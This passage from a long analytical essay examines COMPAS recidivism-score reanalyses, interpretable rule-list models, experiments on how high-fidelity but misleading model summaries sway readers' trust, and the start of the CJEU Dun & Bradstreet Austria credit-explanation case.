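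The regression also includes whether the person later reoffended, which was unknown when the COMPAS software produced the score. Including this is reasonable for testing whether people with the same outcome got different labels, but a poor choice for describing how the software calculates those labels.

### Recovering the age curve

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to reconstruct part of the formula. They combined ProPublica's data with probation records from the county clerk. This gave them all four items on criminal involvement, eight of the nine on past violence and three of the five on noncompliance (breaking the terms of probation or parole). They had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on drug use.

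They started from the developer's guide for practitioners, which gives the violent score as a weighted sum:

$$-w_1(\text{age}) - w_2(\text{age at first arrest}) + w_3(\text{violence}) + w_4(\text{work, education}) + w_5(\text{noncompliance})$$

Only the two ages can lower this score, so the lowest possible score at a given age belongs to someone whose first arrest is the current one and who has zero on everything else. That person's two ages are equal, so the score is $-(w_1+w_2)$ times age. If the published formula is right, a plot of the lowest score at each age should be a straight line.

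The plot shows a curve instead. Rudin and colleagues approximated it with straight segments, which get flatter as people get older:

| Age | Change in the violent score per extra year |
|---|---|
| Up to about 22 | −0.205 |
| 22 to 35 | −0.070 |
| 35 to 48 | −0.040 |
| Over 48 | −0.026 |

An extra year of age lowers the score about eight times as much at 20 as at 50. The general score curves less, with slopes of −0.056, −0.033 and −0.021.

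The data include more young people, so extreme scores are more likely to turn up at those ages. To test whether this affected the curve, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, the preprint of the same study, sampled at most 150 people of each age, and the curve barely moved. They also found that several people of the same age, in one case seven, had exactly the same lowest score, as one would expect if only age contributed to it.

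The evidence for a curve is good, though it rests on only 92 people for the violent score and 100 for the general one. It also depends on the assumption that these people scored zero on the items Rudin and colleagues couldn't see.

### How a badly shaped age term can look like race

Suppose a score depends on age alone and follows the violent curve. Someone aged 28 then scores −3.07 and someone aged 40 scores −3.75. Both ages fall in ProPublica's middle band. Now imagine 100 Black and 100 white defendants in that band, with the Black defendants younger on average:

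| | Aged 28 | Aged 40 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 70 | 30 | −3.28 |
| White defendants | 30 | 70 | −3.55 |

An analyst who fits a linear regression to these scores, using the age band and race, gets a misleading result:

1. All 200 people are in the same band, so the age variable can't distinguish between them.
2. Their scores still vary, because 28-year-olds score higher than 40-year-olds.
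3. Race partly predicts who is 28, so including it reduces the error.
4. The regression gives being Black a coefficient of −3.28 − (−3.55) = +0.27, although the score ignores race completely.

If the analyst replaces the band with the true age curve, the coefficient drops to zero. The same thing can happen when the regression predicts labels. If the cut-off for "medium" falls between the two scores, 70% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants get the higher label.

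This error could also occur in the real data, because the median age at scoring was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. But the three bands already account for some of that difference, and the 70/30 split is invented, so the example doesn't show how much of ProPublica's 0.477 comes from age. Refitting ProPublica's regression with the curve in place of the bands would be the direct way to find out.

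Rudin and colleagues, who criticized ProPublica's analysis, also made a mistake about age in their preprint. They wrote that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age, but ProPublica's published table lists age bands. They corrected this in the 2020 version.

### Predicting the scores with and without race

Instead of refitting the regression, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each raw score and tried to predict what was left. They did this with and without race, using a linear model and three flexible machine-learning methods. These were random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines (which separate cases with a curved boundary or fit a curved surface to them). The table gives the typical error (root mean square error), so lower is better:

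| Method | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violent score, without race | Violent score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Rudin and colleagues conclude that the models predict about equally well without race, and hypothesize that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are known. They don't dispute ProPublica's arithmetic, having found a race coefficient of 0.521 when they repeated its regression on slightly different data, but they dispute the inference that COMPAS depends on race. An accurate model of COMPAS that uses race doesn't prove this, because another model may be almost as accurate without race, and output fidelity alone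 isn't enough to choose between them. In separate work they cite, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici considered all the models that approximate COMPAS closely and found the ones that rely on race most and least.

"About equally well" is a fair description of the table, but a small improvement in overall prediction is compatible with an average difference between groups that some people would consider important. Including race lowers the error in all eight comparisons, by 2% to 3%. Suppose a yes/no variable shifts the score by $\delta$, applies to a share $q$ of people and is unrelated to the other variables. Adding it to the model lowers the mean squared error by $\delta^2 q(1-q)$. For the linear model of the general score, the reduction is $0.573^2 - 0.562^2 \approx 0.0125$. About half of the defendants are Black, so this rough calculation gives a $\delta$ of about 0.22. On the general age curve,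 that is the size of the effect of being four years younger for someone under 33.

Such a difference would not prove ProPublica right either. The models had no data on work, education or drug use, so race could be a proxy for those items, as it was for age in the example above. The reanalysis therefore undermines the claim that the regression isolated the effect of race, but it does not establish that the true effect is zero.

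Rudin and colleagues also think the error counts are weak evidence of bias. They tested a rule that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Its false alarm rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its rate of missed reoffenders was about 10 points higher for white defendants. These gaps are around half the size of those ProPublica found for COMPAS. They argue that ProPublica must consider age a legitimate factor, since it controlled for age in its regression, and so can't treat gaps that age may explain as bias. The test does show that the gaps alone don't reveal what a formula contains. But the counts remain correct, and someone could reasonably accept age as a control in a regression and still object to a score that wrongly flags one group at twice the rate of another.

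### What the reanalysis leaves open

Rudin and colleagues say they can't verify their hypotheses, because only the designers know the formula. Their method assumes that the score is a sum of separate contributions and that nothing except the two ages can lower it. Both assumptions come from the developer's documentation, which they had found to be unreliable about age.

Their most surprising result was that criminal history seemed to have little effect on either score. They listed several possible explanations, including flaws in their data and differences in how the county calculates the items. One of these turned out to matter, because the software counts arrests, according to Northpointe's reply, and the reanalysis had counted charges. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), the researchers switched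 to arrests, and a clearer relationship between the general score and criminal history began to appear. The preprint shows that Rudin and colleagues already knew that COMPAS appeared to count arrests. They used charges because the arrest records lacked the statute numbers needed to classify offences, and they expected similar results.

### The replies

Northpointe had already accused ProPublica of "misspecified regression models" in 2016, so the company and Rudin's team agree on this point. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a 2016 response to ProPublica by Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, concludes that the investigation failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. ProPublica defended its work in a 2016 "Technical Response to Northpointe", which CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars* includes in its teaching materials on the dispute. ProPublica wrote that response before Rudin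 and colleagues published the age curve, so it does not address their argument about age.

Rudin and colleagues quote Northpointe's 2020 reply to their reanalysis, which said they had mistaken a "clearly informal description" for a complete technical account. Northpointe said the guide was for practitioners, and that discussing how the software transforms variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues answered that the description was an equation. They took the reply as a sign that the software does transform age in some nonlinear way.

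Northpointe's defence is partly reasonable, because a guide may simplify, but the company didn't mark where its guide did so. The guide's equation shows a minus sign in front of the weight for age, and nothing in it suggests that age is first transformed by a nonlinear function. Careful readers took this simplified explanation for the whole model.

The company also said that every agency using the tool has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues replied that "agency" does not include the person being scored. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), a defendant challenged the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Since that case, reports to Wisconsin courts must warn that the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors.

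### A rule list that is the model

Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining* makes the general case for using readable models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. COMPAS supports the argument well, because outsiders have fitted several different surrogates to it and still can't agree on what it does.

Her example is a short rule for predicting arrest within two years. It comes from CORELS, a program that Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017) attributes to Rudin, Elaine Angelino, Margo Seltzer and two students. The rule is:

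- Predict arrest if the person is male and aged 19 or 20.
- Predict arrest if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three earlier offences.
- Predict arrest if the person has more than three earlier offences.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches possible rule lists, scoring each by its share of wrong predictions plus a small penalty for every rule. It builds lists from the top down. If the first few rules make so many mistakes that no continuation could beat the best list found so far, it discards every list that starts that way. When no lists remain to check, it has proved that no other list made from the same conditions has a better score.

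CORELS fitted this model to arrests, not to COMPAS scores, so it isn't a surrogate for COMPAS, although it looks like the bank's three-line summary. A court that used it would decide by those four lines.

Readers can also see what is wrong with the rule. Among people with no record, it predicts arrest for a man of 20 but not for a woman of 20 or a man of 18. Anyone who objects to treating men and women differently can point to the line that does so. Rudin and colleagues offer the rule as an illustration, not a recommendation. They use it to show that people can criticize a visible model in this way, whereas they had to argue for years about whether COMPAS has a comparable fault.

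### Accuracy on tables, and on other data

Rudin's argument is much stronger if interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes, and for predicting reoffending, the evidence mostly suggests they are. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of model on data from Broward County and Kentucky. The models predicted six types of crime over six months and two years, and the black boxes were not significantly better on any of the 12 tasks. Several interpretable models were also more accurate than COMPAS, and some fit in a table on one page.

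Rudin co-wrote the study, and her group produced much of the other evidence, but researchers outside her group have reported similar results, including Tollenaar and van der Heijden, who compared several kinds of reoffending model in 2013. The gap isn't always zero. In the preprint of the COMPAS reanalysis, logistic regression without race got 33.0% of predictions of general reoffending wrong, compared with 29.8% for the best black box. Part of that gap may be noise, because the same black box's error rate rose to 31.3% when race was added. For violent reoffending, all the methods were within a percentage point of each other.

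These comparisons predate the large networks for tabular data that Biloš and colleagues examined in 2026. Their one-sentence rules succeeded on most datasets, which suggests that the last step of a strong tabular model can be very simple. But the rule for TabICLv2 works on the network's internal representations, so a person can't apply it without running the network, and it is not a readable model in Rudin's sense. Their standard also allows a difference of up to 3 percentage points in accuracy, which can matter when many people are affected. Showing that small rule lists keep up with the newest networks would require a direct comparison on the same data, as in the study by Wang and colleagues.

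The argument is weaker for tasks where the individual inputs are not meaningful. A radiologist cannot interpret a rule about the brightness of one pixel the way a judge can interpret "more than three earlier offences". Simple models may also compare unusually well with complex ones on reoffending because it is so hard to predict. ProPublica's counts imply that COMPAS labels were right for 65% of defendants, while predicting "no reoffending" for everyone would have been right for 55%. When so much of the outcome is unpredictable from the available data, a complex model can improve little on a simple one. The lack of an accuracy gap between them here is therefore not good evidence that there is none for medical images or written text.

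### Cost and secrecy

Readable models also cost money, because someone has to collect clean data, choose sensible conditions and maintain the model. Wang and colleagues found that models trained in one place tended to work less well in another, and recommend training them locally and updating them over time. That is expensive for a small county, which may also have too few cases to train on. But black boxes have the same problem, so the finding is not a reason to prefer them. Rudin and colleagues expect academics to build readable models for the courts for free. They may well be right about the first version, but academics are likely to find maintaining a tool for decades less attractive.

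Companies have a stronger objection, because a formula short enough to memorize is easy to copy. Rudin and colleagues accept that intellectual property encourages companies to invest in research, and that COMPAS took years of work. They reply that protecting such investment makes little sense when free models predict just as well. This argument is convincing for reoffending, which has good public models, but less so in a field where only one company has a useful model. A company could also publish its formula under a patent and still stop competitors from selling it. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues welcomed signs that Northpointe was trying to make its model public this way.

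The harm from keeping the COMPAS formula secret is clearest in the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after someone entered incorrect information in his assessment. He found the error but couldn't show that it had changed his score, because he didn't know the formula. Such errors are probably common. If 1% of entries are wrong, a form with 26 relevant items has at least one error about 23% of the time. Data entry errors also affect simple scoring systems. In California, a mistyped criminal record in a very simple system led to the release of a man who then killed a bystander. But if the formula is published, a defendant who spots a wrong entry can recalculate the score and show the court what difference it makes.

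## The bail experiment: how rule summaries changed readers' trust

Unlike the COMPAS guide, which seems to have misled its readers by accident, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, misled readers deliberately to test whether a high-fidelity summary could do it. They built a bail model that used race and gender, then showed law students either the model or one of three rule summaries of it. Hardly anyone who saw the model trusted it, but most of those who saw a summary that left out race and gender trusted the model.

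### The model and its summaries

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Lakkaraju and Bastani used records from 1990 to 2009 of about 32,000 defendants whom state courts had released on bail. Each record has 37 features, and defendants count as "risky" if they fled or committed a new crime after release.

The researchers recruited 47 law students. Sixteen said they knew the bail process in depth, and the other 31 had at least some familiarity with it. Each student marked which of the 37 features a bail model should use and which it should leave out. The students most wanted the model to leave out race and gender and to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

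Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that the students were likely to reject. It uses race and gender, ignores both of the most wanted features, and is right about 83% of the defendants kept out of training. It consists of readable rules, so the researchers could show it to some of the students and check that they did reject it:

- Defendants who are not African American are risky if they have an earlier felony and an "active" crime status, and not risky if they have no earlier convictions.
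- African American defendants are risky if they are men who don't pay rent, or if they have no college education and don't live with a partner. They are not risky if they are 35 or older with children, or if they earn at least $70,000.
- Everyone else is not risky.

Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model or one summary, chosen at random, and said yes or no to whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. The results were:

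| What the student saw | Race and gender included | Jail terms and missed court dates included | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| A summary | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| A summary | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| A summary | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The students also wrote down their reasons, and these depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

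The summary that persuaded 88% of its readers to trust the model looks nothing like the model. It sorts defendants by current charge and number of earlier arrests, then uses details such as jail terms, missed court dates, home ownership and children. One example is a 30-year-old Black man who has no children, earns little, doesn't pay rent, has no earlier arrests and now faces a misdemeanour charge. The model labels him risky but would label a white man with the same record not risky, while the summary labels both men not risky. The summary's fidelity of 98.2%, measured on about 8,000 defendants, means that it disagreed with the model about roughly 140 of them.

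The instructions told every student that the explanations were correlational, not causal, so a summary that omits race is not evidence that the model ignores race. Most students who saw such a summary either missed this implication or didn't think it mattered. The warning may still have reduced trust a little, but every group received it, so there was no comparison to test this.

### Why high fidelity was no protection

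It is natural to expect a summary that matches a model almost perfectly to use roughly the same features. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that it need not, using the earlier example of a model that depends only on $x_2$ and an explanation that depends only on $x_1$. Here $x_2$ is a forbidden feature, such as race, and $x_1$ an acceptable one. The two rules give different outputs only when one feature is negative and the other isn't:

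$$\Pr[E \ne B] = \Pr[x_1 \ge 0 > x_2] + \Pr[x_2 \ge 0 > x_1]$$

In the proof, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, so both terms are zero. Testing on more data of the same kind would never reveal that the model uses the forbidden feature, because such data contains no inputs that could separate the two rules.

Real features rarely agree so well. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both follow a standard bell curve and have correlation $\rho$, the probability of disagreement is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, which gives:

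| Correlation | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 95.5% |
| 0.9 | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 0 | 50% |

On these assumptions, a single feature would need a correlation of about 0.998 with race to give a fidelity of 98.2%. No feature in the bail data is likely to track race that closely.

But high fidelity is easier to achieve when one output is much more common than the other, as with "approve everyone" in the loan example. Suppose a model labels a defendant risky if he is Black, and 100 of 1,000 defendants are Black. One postcode is home to 95 of them and 15 white defendants. The summary "risky if he lives in that postcode" is wrong about the 5 Black defendants who live elsewhere and the 15 white defendants who live there. The correlation between race and postcode is only about 0.9, but the summary's fidelity is 98% because both rules label the 885 defendants who are neither Black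 nor in the postcode as not risky. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report how many defendants their model labels risky. If it is a small minority, their fidelity figures of 97% to 99% are less impressive than they look. They also don't report fidelity by race, and it could be much lower for Black defendants, as in the group comparisons described earlier.

They have a more general theorem for imperfect substitutes. Call a model or a summary acceptable if it includes the features people want and leaves out the ones they object to. Let $L$ be the rate of disagreement between two rules, $E$ the best summary of the model $B$ and $E_+$ an acceptable one. Then

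$$L(E_+, B) \le L(E, B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is how often the best acceptable model disagrees with $B$, and $\epsilon_A$ is the extra error from requiring the summary of that model to be acceptable too. The published definition of $\epsilon_A$ appears to subtract its two terms in the wrong order, but the inequality holds once they are swapped. The proof uses only the fact that if two rules disagree on an input, any other rule must disagree with at least one of them.

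If the best summary of a model is wrong 2% of the time, an acceptable model could differ from the original on only 3% of inputs, and $\epsilon_A$ is 1%, then an acceptable summary exists with an error of at most 2% + 2 × 3% + 1% = 9%. So whenever the acceptable features are enough to reconstruct most of a model's decisions, someone can write a fairly faithful summary that conceals the other features. In the bail data, leaving out race and gender lowered fidelity only from 98.9% to 98.2%, a difference of around 56 defendants in the test data.

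The theorem that such a summary is "potentially misleading" assumes a simplified reader who trusts any acceptable summary with enough fidelity. Only an experiment can show whether real people behave that way.

A supervisor who can submit inputs can catch the problem simply by entering the same defendant twice and changing only the race. If the summary that most students trusted were right, the output would never change, but it does for the 30-year-old man in the earlier example.

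A high-fidelity summary that leaves out race is still informative. If it matches the model on 98.2% of defendants, then most of the model's decisions could have come from a rule that never mentions race. A student who cared only about how many people the model detains might reasonably find that reassuring, but one who objects to treating two people with the same record differently would not. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, later found that simple stand-ins such as rule lists can look considerably fairer than the model they explain, with little loss of fidelity.

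### How much 41 students can show

Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report the size of each group. Their percentages fit 1 of 11 students, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 8 of 9, which adds up to 40 instead of 41. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore rough:

| What the student saw | Share who trusted the model | Rough interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% | 0% to 41% |
| Summary with race and gender, and with the wanted features | 10% | 0% to 45% |
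| Summary with neither | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| Summary with the wanted features only | 88% | 52% to 100% |

The main result holds despite these wide intervals. On the reconstructed counts, 2 of 21 students trusted the model when the rule summary included race and gender, compared with 15 of 19 when it left them out. If the omission made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments.

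The other claims are weaker. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that including the wanted features raised trust further, from 70% to 88%, but a gap that size between such small groups would arise by chance more than half the time. They also say experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model after seeing the most persuasive summary than after seeing the model itself. If one more of the 11 students who saw the model had trusted it, that figure would have fallen to about 4.9.

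A larger sample wouldn't fix some of the experiment's problems. All the students had already taken the survey about which features a bail model should leave out. That may have primed them to look for race and gender and to relax when they found neither, so people who haven't just considered the question might react less strongly in both directions. The students also had to answer yes or no and couldn't ask for more information, though a careful reader of a summary probably should. The question described the explanation as the product of "state-of-the-art ML", which may have encouraged trust. And the experiment used a single model, built to be objectionable and paired with summaries built to hide that. It is good evidence that a faithful summary can mislead informed readers, but it doesn't show how often summaries written in good faith do so.

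The six students who were not in the main experiment could question the model through a program. If they asked how the model treats defendants of different races, for example, the program replied with rules sorted by race. Only one of the six trusted the model (16.7%), close to the 9.1% for students who saw the model itself, and Lakkaraju and Bastani present such questioning as a possible remedy. With six people, the interval runs from about 0% to 64%, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence. The remedy also depends on readers knowing what to ask. These students had named race and gender as forbidden features, but the loan applicant from earlier has no reason to ask about the number of open accounts if her summary mentions only debts.

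### When fidelity is low enough to notice

The bail summaries all had nearly the same fidelity, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of the features. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert varied fidelity in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019). Their participants played a social media administrator identifying offensive tweets. Each person labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled the same 15 again with a classifier's help. Participants were told only that the second set was "very similar" to the first.

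The classifiers were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and the researchers made the worst one by training it on reversed labels. Some participants saw only the classifier's label. Others also saw four highlighted words, either the ones that mattered most to the classifier or ones picked at random. To check fidelity, the researchers gave each classifier only the four highlighted words. The classifiers gave their original label at least 97% of the time with the words that mattered most, and between 72% and 77% of the time with the random ones.

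Of 327 participants, 286 gave usable answers, or about 32 for each of the nine combinations. Their average trust on a five-point questionnaire was:

| Classifier accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanation's fidelity did, and adding an explanation never raised reported trust. Fidelity made a clear difference only for the medium-accuracy classifier, where random highlights lowered trust and faithful ones didn't.

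Participants' behavior didn't match the trust they reported. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often participants changed a correct label to a wrong one because the classifier had chosen it. With the best classifier, participants did this in 36% of the possible cases when they saw faithful highlights, 17% when they saw random ones and 6% when they saw none. So the group that reported the most trust was the least likely to copy the classifier's mistakes. This result is quite uncertain, because each person had only about one chance to make such a change with the best classifier, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous. If the result is right, even a faithful explanation can make people follow a model's errors more often.

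Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that a high-fidelity explanation can't trick users into trusting a bad classifier. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because a classifier that is wrong 97% of the time is easy to spot when the text is in plain English. The bail students couldn't check the model this way, since they never saw its decisions on individual defendants, and the rules they read sounded sensible. Papenmeier and colleagues also say that researchers still need to test explanations that look meaningful to people but don't reflect the model.

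Other experiments have found that explanations do raise reported trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people rated a system that suggests settings for an optimization task. Adding an explanation raised their overall trust score whether it came as a picture, a set of rules or ordinary language, with no significant difference between the formats. Their ratings of how well they could understand and predict the system didn't rise as consistently. It would be worrying if people trusted a system more without feeling they understood it better, although the study wasn't designed to test whether the extra trust was deserved.

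### Data scientists misread explanations too

Specialists may not read explanations any more critically. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists census records, a model trained to predict income and a tool for explaining the model. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model, which can be read directly.

The researchers had planted faults of the kind that data scientists meet at work. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at that age. The table shows how many of the 11 noticed each problem:

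| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may no longer apply | 10 |
| Finding improvements from a few wrong predictions | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 |
| The same information included as two features | 3 |
| Arbitrary bands for working hours | 3 |
| One job category split under three names | 1 |

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, even with a tutorial. Many leaned towards deploying the model despite noticing something suspicious about it, even when Kaur and colleagues showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, though this was less common among more experienced participants. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts.

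In this study, the additive model's charts show the model itself, so they can't be unfaithful to it. Some people who used the model still trusted too much and misread the charts. Replacing black boxes with readable models, as Rudin proposes, therefore removes errors caused by a mismatch between summary and model, but readers can still misunderstand what they see.

A larger experiment found that specialists could do worse with explanations than without them. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Compared with a control group that worked with ordinary code, those given static charts from interpretability tools spent a fifth as long on the task, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked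 out a striking result afterwards.

They attribute the drop to people settling for an answer that seems good enough. Their example is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Asked what would change the prediction for a 37-year-old first-class passenger from "survived" to "died", someone might say "make her 70", because the charts show lower survival among older people. That answer is plausible but wrong, because her first-class ticket changes the effect of age.

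Interactive tools that let people vary inputs and see what would happen didn't solve the problem. Users of these tools also gave less accurate answers than the control group, found the work more effortful and rated the tools as less usable. This seems to conflict with the result for the six law students, who mostly rejected the bail model after exploring it. The likely reason for the difference is that the law students had one obvious question to ask, about race and gender, and the answer settled the matter for them, while the practitioners had to work out which of many possible questions mattered.

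### Explanations of a model read as facts about the world

Researchers make a different mistake when they use an explanation of a model as evidence about the world the model was trained on. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for this mistake in business research. They found more than 700 papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME, and went through them until they had 150 that used one of the two to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data, and another 15% used wording that readers could take that way. About three quarters of the papers that drew such conclusions had appeared in leading journals.

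Typical claims were that a feature has a positive effect on an outcome, that one feature matters more than another, or that a few features matter most. In one case, the researchers used a model's SHAP values as a guide to which smartphone features customers prefer.

We can learn about the world from an explanation of a model only if the explanation is faithful to the model and the model is right about the data. Ragodos and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using 5,000 simulated loan applicants and an approval rule they wrote themselves. They trained a neural network that predicted approval with 86% accuracy, then used SHAP to explain its decision about an applicant they call John. SHAP gave late payments the largest positive value and being married the largest negative one. In the true rule, late payments count against an applicant and being married counts slightly in his favour.

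The value for late payments can be a correct statement about John and still mislead a reader. SHAP measures what a feature contributes compared with its average. For a simple weighted sum with independent features, the value for feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of the feature, $x_j$ is the applicant's value and $\bar{x}_j$ is the average. John has no late payments, and the average applicant has 12. The simulated rule gives late payments a weight of −0.75 after rescaling, and John is about 1.73 standard deviations below the average, so this formula gives him −0.75 × −1.73, or about +1.3. The positive value means that John benefits from having fewer late payments than most people. A reader who takes it to mean that late payments help applicants has reversed the effect. The value for being married is a different matter, because John is married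 and the true weight is positive, so this formula would give a positive value. The network probably learned that effect wrongly.

Ragodos and colleagues sensibly advise business researchers to use such explanations to suggest hypotheses and then test them separately. Their simulation favors SHAP and LIME because the true rule is so simple. The 42% figure is less certain, since it depends on how they interpreted each paper's wording, and the 150 papers weren't a random sample. Some of the claims in that 42% of papers may well be true, but the explanations don't establish them.

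### Do warnings and stated limits help?

If readers trust summaries too much, the obvious remedy is to tell them where the summaries fail. The closest large test of this remedy used warnings about a model rather than about an explanation. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) recruited 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system that assesses photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. Each person saw 15 cases, each with the system's melanoma score, a reliability score for that prediction, and a map of the pixels that influenced it.

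Before starting, people received one of five introductions. One had no examples, one had examples of confident predictions, one had examples of unconfident predictions, and one had both. The fifth had both and also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the system's output a great deal. A check showed that people noticed this warning, but it had little effect on their trust. Compared with the introduction without examples, it made a small and inconsistent difference to how people rated individual cases. Any difference in overall trust in the system disappeared once the analysis accounted for factors such as a person's general tendency to trust AI.

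Ventura and colleagues also predicted that people's trust would come to match the system's real performance over the 15 cases, but found no evidence that it did. The study was large and registered in advance, so these null results deserve weight, though 15 cases gave people little time to learn.

The researchers suggest that the particular cases people saw had much more influence than the introduction, but this may be partly an artefact of how they measured it. There were five sets of cases, and the system's accuracy differed between them. The set a person saw explained about 6% of the variation in trust ratings on individual cases, but about 31% of the variation in the gap between those ratings and the system's accuracy. If everyone answered 70%, people who saw a set on which the system was 73% accurate would be 3 points off, and people who saw a set on which it was 50% accurate would be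 20 points off. The set would then explain all of the variation in the gap, even though nobody's rating had been affected by the cases they saw. The 6% is therefore probably a better guide to how much people responded to the cases.

In the opening check of *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 people compared two models with different percentage estimates and rated the second about 0.7 standard deviations more trustworthy. This shows that people took the estimates into account when rating their trust, but not that they trusted the models the right amount.

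In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) changed the numbers in a different way, by calibrating a model's scores so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone didn't bring people's decisions closer to the model's predictions, but further adjusting the scores for how people tend to misjudge probabilities did. Neither change affected how much people said they trusted the model. As in the tweet experiment, what people did didn't match what they said about trust, so a study that measures only one could easily miss an effect.

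The most promising result comes from changing when people see a warning. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons against the AI's advice. Showing them only when a user's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%. Showing them every time worked less well, and in one setting highly trusting users did worse than with none. People may stop reading a warning that is always there. If so, a standard line at the bottom of every loan summary would help less than a specific warning to the self-employed applicants for whom the summary often fails.

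Some evidence also suggests that people respond when they can tell that something is missing. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations of how an input would have to change to get a different output. It reports that people relied on the system significantly more than a control group only when the explanation gave a range of values instead of a single one, and that this effect vanished when key features were hidden from them. The bail students were in a harder position, because a summary that left out race gave them no sign that the model used it.

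None of these experiments varied what readers were told about a summary's fidelity, but the bail study could be adapted to do so. One group would get the most persuasive summary with its 98.2% figure, and another would get the same summary plus a line saying that nobody had tested whether the model responds to race. If 80% of the first group trusted the model, detecting a drop to 60% in the second would take about 80 people per group, roughly four times as many participants as Lakkaraju and Bastani had.

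## Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria: a credit explanation that contradicted the decision

Unlike the students in the bail experiment, a refused applicant can compare the explanation with a decision about their own case. In Austria, a mobile phone company turned down a customer, whom the court papers call CK, because an automated assessment found her credit too poor for a contract costing €10 a month. She asked the credit agency to explain, and its answer implied that her credit was very good. The dispute led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what such an explanation must contain.

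### CK's request

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Article 22 permits them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly agrees. The person affected can usually contest the decision, give her own view and ask for a human to step in. To help her do this, Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

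A credit agency can owe the explanation even though the phone company is the one that refuses the customer. In 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it.

CK's agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, shared a score with her and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Austria's data protection authority ordered it to explain more. The firm appealed, arguing that its method was a trade secret, but in October 2019 a federal court ruled that it had infringed CK's rights. The firm had two weeks to provide meaningful information or properly justify why it couldn't. It provided nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined because it thought the firm had already told CK enough.

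CK challenged the City's refusal at the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court. The court thought that the excellent rating in the firm's answer obviously contradicted the phone company's conclusion, and that the firm's information was highly likely to be false. It argued that the right to an explanation would be empty if firms could lawfully give false ones. It asked the Court of Justice whether CK must be able to check what the firm had told her.

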